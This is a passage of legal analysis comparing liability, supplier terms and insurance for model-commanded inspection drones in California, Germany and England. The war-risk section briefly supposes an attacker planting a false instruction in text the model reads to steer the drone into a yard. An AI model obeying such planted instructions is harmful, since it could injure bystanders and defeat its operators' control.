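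Cases from other areas of law differ on whether software counts as goods. In *St Albans v International Computers*, the court thought that a disk containing a program was goods, but that the same program transferred without a disk was not. In *Software Incubator*, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that a downloaded program could count as goods if the customer paid for a permanent licence. That ruling helps someone suing over purchased flight software more than it helps the neighbour, because a firm that pays a monthly fee to use a hosted model has no permanent licence to it.

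Timing is also an obstacle, because the 1987 Act generally covers only defects that were present when the producer supplied the product. If the supplier replaced the model the day before the drone hit the neighbour, the neighbour would have to argue that the replacement was a new product. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect. England has no equivalent rule yet. The Law Commission began a separate project on product liability in 2025, and this is one of the gaps it should close.

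The neighbour may have a complaint even if the drone touches nobody. Section 76 protects an aircraft from claims for trespass or nuisance if it flies at a reasonable height and complies with air navigation orders. Many of the rules that matter for drones are now in other legislation, so requiring compliance with those orders does little to protect a householder. The Law Commission's Recommendation 30 would make the protection depend on obeying the aviation rules relevant to intrusion. A firm whose drone hovered low over the yard in breach of those rules could then face a claim even if nobody was injured.

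The three systems treat the injury as follows:

| Question | California | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is easiest to sue? | The firm, for its own or its pilot's negligence | The firm, as keeper | The firm, as owner |
| Must the neighbour prove carelessness? | Yes, unless a product was defective | No | No |
| Why does it matter that the model chose the waypoint? | It affects whether anyone was careless | It affects who reimburses the firm | It affects who reimburses the firm |
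| Can the neighbour make a no-fault claim against the model's supplier? | Perhaps, if a court treats the model as a product | Yes, if the new law covers the model and it was defective | Doubtful for a hosted model |

### The model supplier's terms

Companies that sell access to software commonly provide it "as is", limit what they will pay, and forbid certain uses. An injured neighbour never agreed to these terms, so is not bound by them in the United States, the EU or Britain. The EU directive expressly bars contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

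The firm did agree to them. Suppose it pays the neighbour 200,000 and can prove that the supplier was half to blame. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees and the firm pays 200 a month, it can recover at most 2,400 instead of 100,000. Some contracts also require a business customer to reimburse the supplier for claims that arise from its use of the service. If the neighbour sued the supplier and won, the inspection firm could then have to reimburse the supplier. A court may refuse to enforce a particular term, but the firm should not rely on that.

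A ban on dangerous uses would help the supplier in a different way, by letting it argue that the firm had misused the model and that nobody is entitled to expect a product to be safe for a use its maker has forbidden. The argument is much weaker if the supplier did nothing despite knowing that many customers ignored the ban, because courts consider foreseeable use as well as permitted use.

The firm has little bargaining power over a standard chatbot contract. It has more if it buys a complete drone system from a company that has built the model in, and it should ask that company to accept liability for the model's commands. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right to recover damages from a small software company whose defective component it used. Such a waiver would protect a start-up that writes a tool server, but the drone maker would have to bear the loss.

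### When insurance is compulsory

Strict liability is of little use to the neighbour if the firm has no money, so European law combines it with compulsory insurance. Regulation (EC) 785/2004 requires aircraft operators to insure against injury and damage to third parties. The minimum cover for an aircraft under 500 kilograms is 750,000 special drawing rights (an international unit of account) per accident, or roughly €900,000. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kilograms, which covers many hobby flights but not a firm's commercial inspection. German law requires the keeper to insure hobby flights too.

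Britain kept the EU regulation, so the English firm also needs insurance for the inspection. The €200,000 or £200,000 claim fits within the minimum.

Part 107 does not require insurance. A customer may demand it in a contract, and a state or landowner can set its own conditions, but an American firm can comply with every FAA rule on small drones and still have no means of paying an injured neighbour. Californian law therefore leaves the neighbour worse off, with more to prove and less assurance of collecting the money after winning. Congress could fix the collection problem with a modest insurance requirement for commercial flights, without changing who is legally at fault.

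### Would the firm's drone policy pay?

A firm with insurance still has to show that its policy covers the flight that caused the injury. AVN 1C, a standard aircraft policy from the London market, for example, covers only the pilots and uses listed in its schedule and excludes flights for an illegal purpose. It also requires the insured to comply with official safety requirements and to make sure that its employees do. Drone insurers often write their own terms, so the wording of the firm's policy matters more than any general rule.

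The employee with the radio should satisfy a condition about approved pilots if the policy schedule lists that employee. They held final authority and could take over, even though the model chose the waypoint. An employee with only a chat window is in a weaker position. Even if the schedule lists them, the insurer could argue that they weren't piloting the drone, and it could cite British and European law, which may not treat them as a remote pilot.

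A roof inspection is a lawful purpose even if the drone breaks a rule during the flight, so an exclusion for illegal purposes should not apply. A condition that requires compliance with every aviation rule is far riskier for the firm. A flight that injures someone has usually broken at least one rule, so if the insurer could refuse claims for any breach, the policy would cover very few accidents. The firm should ask for wording that excludes only deliberate violations by its managers.

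In English law, the Insurance Act 2015 generally stops an insurer from relying on a breach of these conditions if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. An out-of-date registration label would not defeat the neighbour's claim, but flying without a working override might.

In Germany, if a firm breaks a condition of its compulsory insurance, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay the firm but must generally still pay the victim, up to the compulsory minimum. It can then try to recover the money from the firm. This protection covers only the kind of risk the insurer accepted. The victim might therefore still be paid if the firm broke a condition requiring a trained pilot, but could go unpaid if the policy excluded all flights commanded by AI. Regulators should check that policies meant to meet the legal minimum do not contain such an exclusion.

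When an English business buys a policy, it must disclose the facts that would influence the insurer's decision, and a language model choosing the flight path is very likely one of them. In California, an insurer can void a policy from its start if the customer concealed an important fact, even unintentionally. German law places more of the burden on the insurer, because the customer mainly has to answer the insurer's written questions. In all three places, the firm should tell the insurer in writing which model it uses, what the model can command and how the pilot can override it. It should then get written confirmation that the policy covers those flights.

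A drone policy may also fail to cover both of the firm's roles under the new European law, insuring it as the keeper of an aircraft but not as the manufacturer of a modified one. A press release for German insurance brokers, also titled *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns that the new act could leave businesses with gaps in their cover and urges brokers to check existing policies. The warning is sound for a firm that builds its own model-flown drones, though brokers have an interest in selling more insurance.

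### The 2026 exclusions for generative AI

Many American businesses also have general liability insurance, which covers, for example, a visitor's injuries from slipping on a wet floor. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms that arise out of generative AI. It defines generative AI as systems that learn from data and produce content such as text or code, which would include the model in the roof inspection.

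An AI exclusion in the inspection firm's general liability policy may make no difference, because the standard policy already excludes injuries from aircraft that the insured owns or operates. A firm with a separate aviation policy would claim under that policy, which the AI exclusion does not change. The exclusion matters much more if the firm has added drone cover to its general policy, as some insurers allow, because that policy could then cover the drone but exclude the language model flying it.

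An AI exclusion may take more cover from the other defendants than from the drone operator. The warehouse owner who hired the firm neither owned nor operated the drone, so the aircraft exclusion may not apply to a claim against that owner, but an AI exclusion could remove the cover. The same is true of a small company that sold the tool server and relied on a general policy. In the Californian example, the inspection firm has no insurance, so the neighbour may need the tool server company's. An AI exclusion could therefore reduce what an injured person collects, even if it seems irrelevant to drone operators.

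The wording "arising out of" could also be disputed. If the model drafted a route and the pilot checked it on a map, the firm could argue that the pilot's decision to upload the route caused the injury. The insurer would argue that the injury still arose out of the model's draft. AB 316 would not settle this, because it limits the defences to an injured person's claim, not the terms of an insurance contract, so an insurer could refuse to pay because of the AI's role even when the company cannot use that role as a defence in court.

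### What insurers need to know about the risk

To cover model-flown drones, an insurer needs to estimate how often they will hurt people, but the records are poor. Leloudas and Bulut report that insurers consider drone incidents underreported. British police recorded more than 6,000 incidents involving drones in 2023, while the accident investigators counted 54 in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable because many police reports concern nuisance or suspicious flights, but for many small drones, a failure that injures no one does not have to be reported to the CAA. The law firm Weightmans notes calls for the CAA and the Department for Transport to share data with insurers to help them set realistic prices.

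The British government has promised legislation that would let it set insurance requirements for new kinds of aircraft. In Recommendation 29, the Law Commission asks the government to include in its review of insurance requirements the use of one pilot to fly several drones, the risk of the operation, access to data, and war risk.

Consultees told the Commission that the insurance required should depend on the overall risk of a flight, rather than on the drone's weight or whether the flight is commercial. This makes sense for the roof inspection, because a 2-kilogram drone flying next to an occupied yard with a model that takes 15 seconds to answer is riskier than a heavier drone over an empty field. But weight is easier to check, so the government could keep a minimum based on weight and let insurers or the CAA require more for dangerous operations.

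If one pilot is flying five drones and a faulty command sends them all into a crowd, injuring five people, the insurer may treat it as a single accident, with one policy limit covering all five claims. The Commission found that the government's review had not specifically considered flights with several drones. A fleet whose drones all run the same model should probably have a higher limit than the same number of drones flown by separate pilots, because a single error can affect the whole fleet.

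In aviation insurance, "war risk" includes sabotage and other malicious acts as well as war. A standard London exclusion removes cover for such acts, and insurers sell that cover back for an extra premium. The exclusion could apply if an attacker hid a false instruction in text that the model reads and sent the drone into the yard. The English firm would still owe the neighbour the full £200,000 under section 76. Regulation 785/2004 requires commercial operators to insure against sabotage and unlawful seizure, so the firm should make sure that it has bought the cover back.

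The most useful way to improve insurers' access to data would be to record failures that hurt nobody. If a model sends drones towards the wrong property once in 500 inspections and safety pilots stop nearly all of them, almost none of these errors will appear in accident reports. An insurer that sees only those reports could charge too little, or give a discount to a firm that removes its safety pilot. Firms could send insurers a short report each time a pilot overrides the model, including the distance to the nearest person. Insurers would have to promise not to raise the premium for each honest report, or firms would stop reporting.
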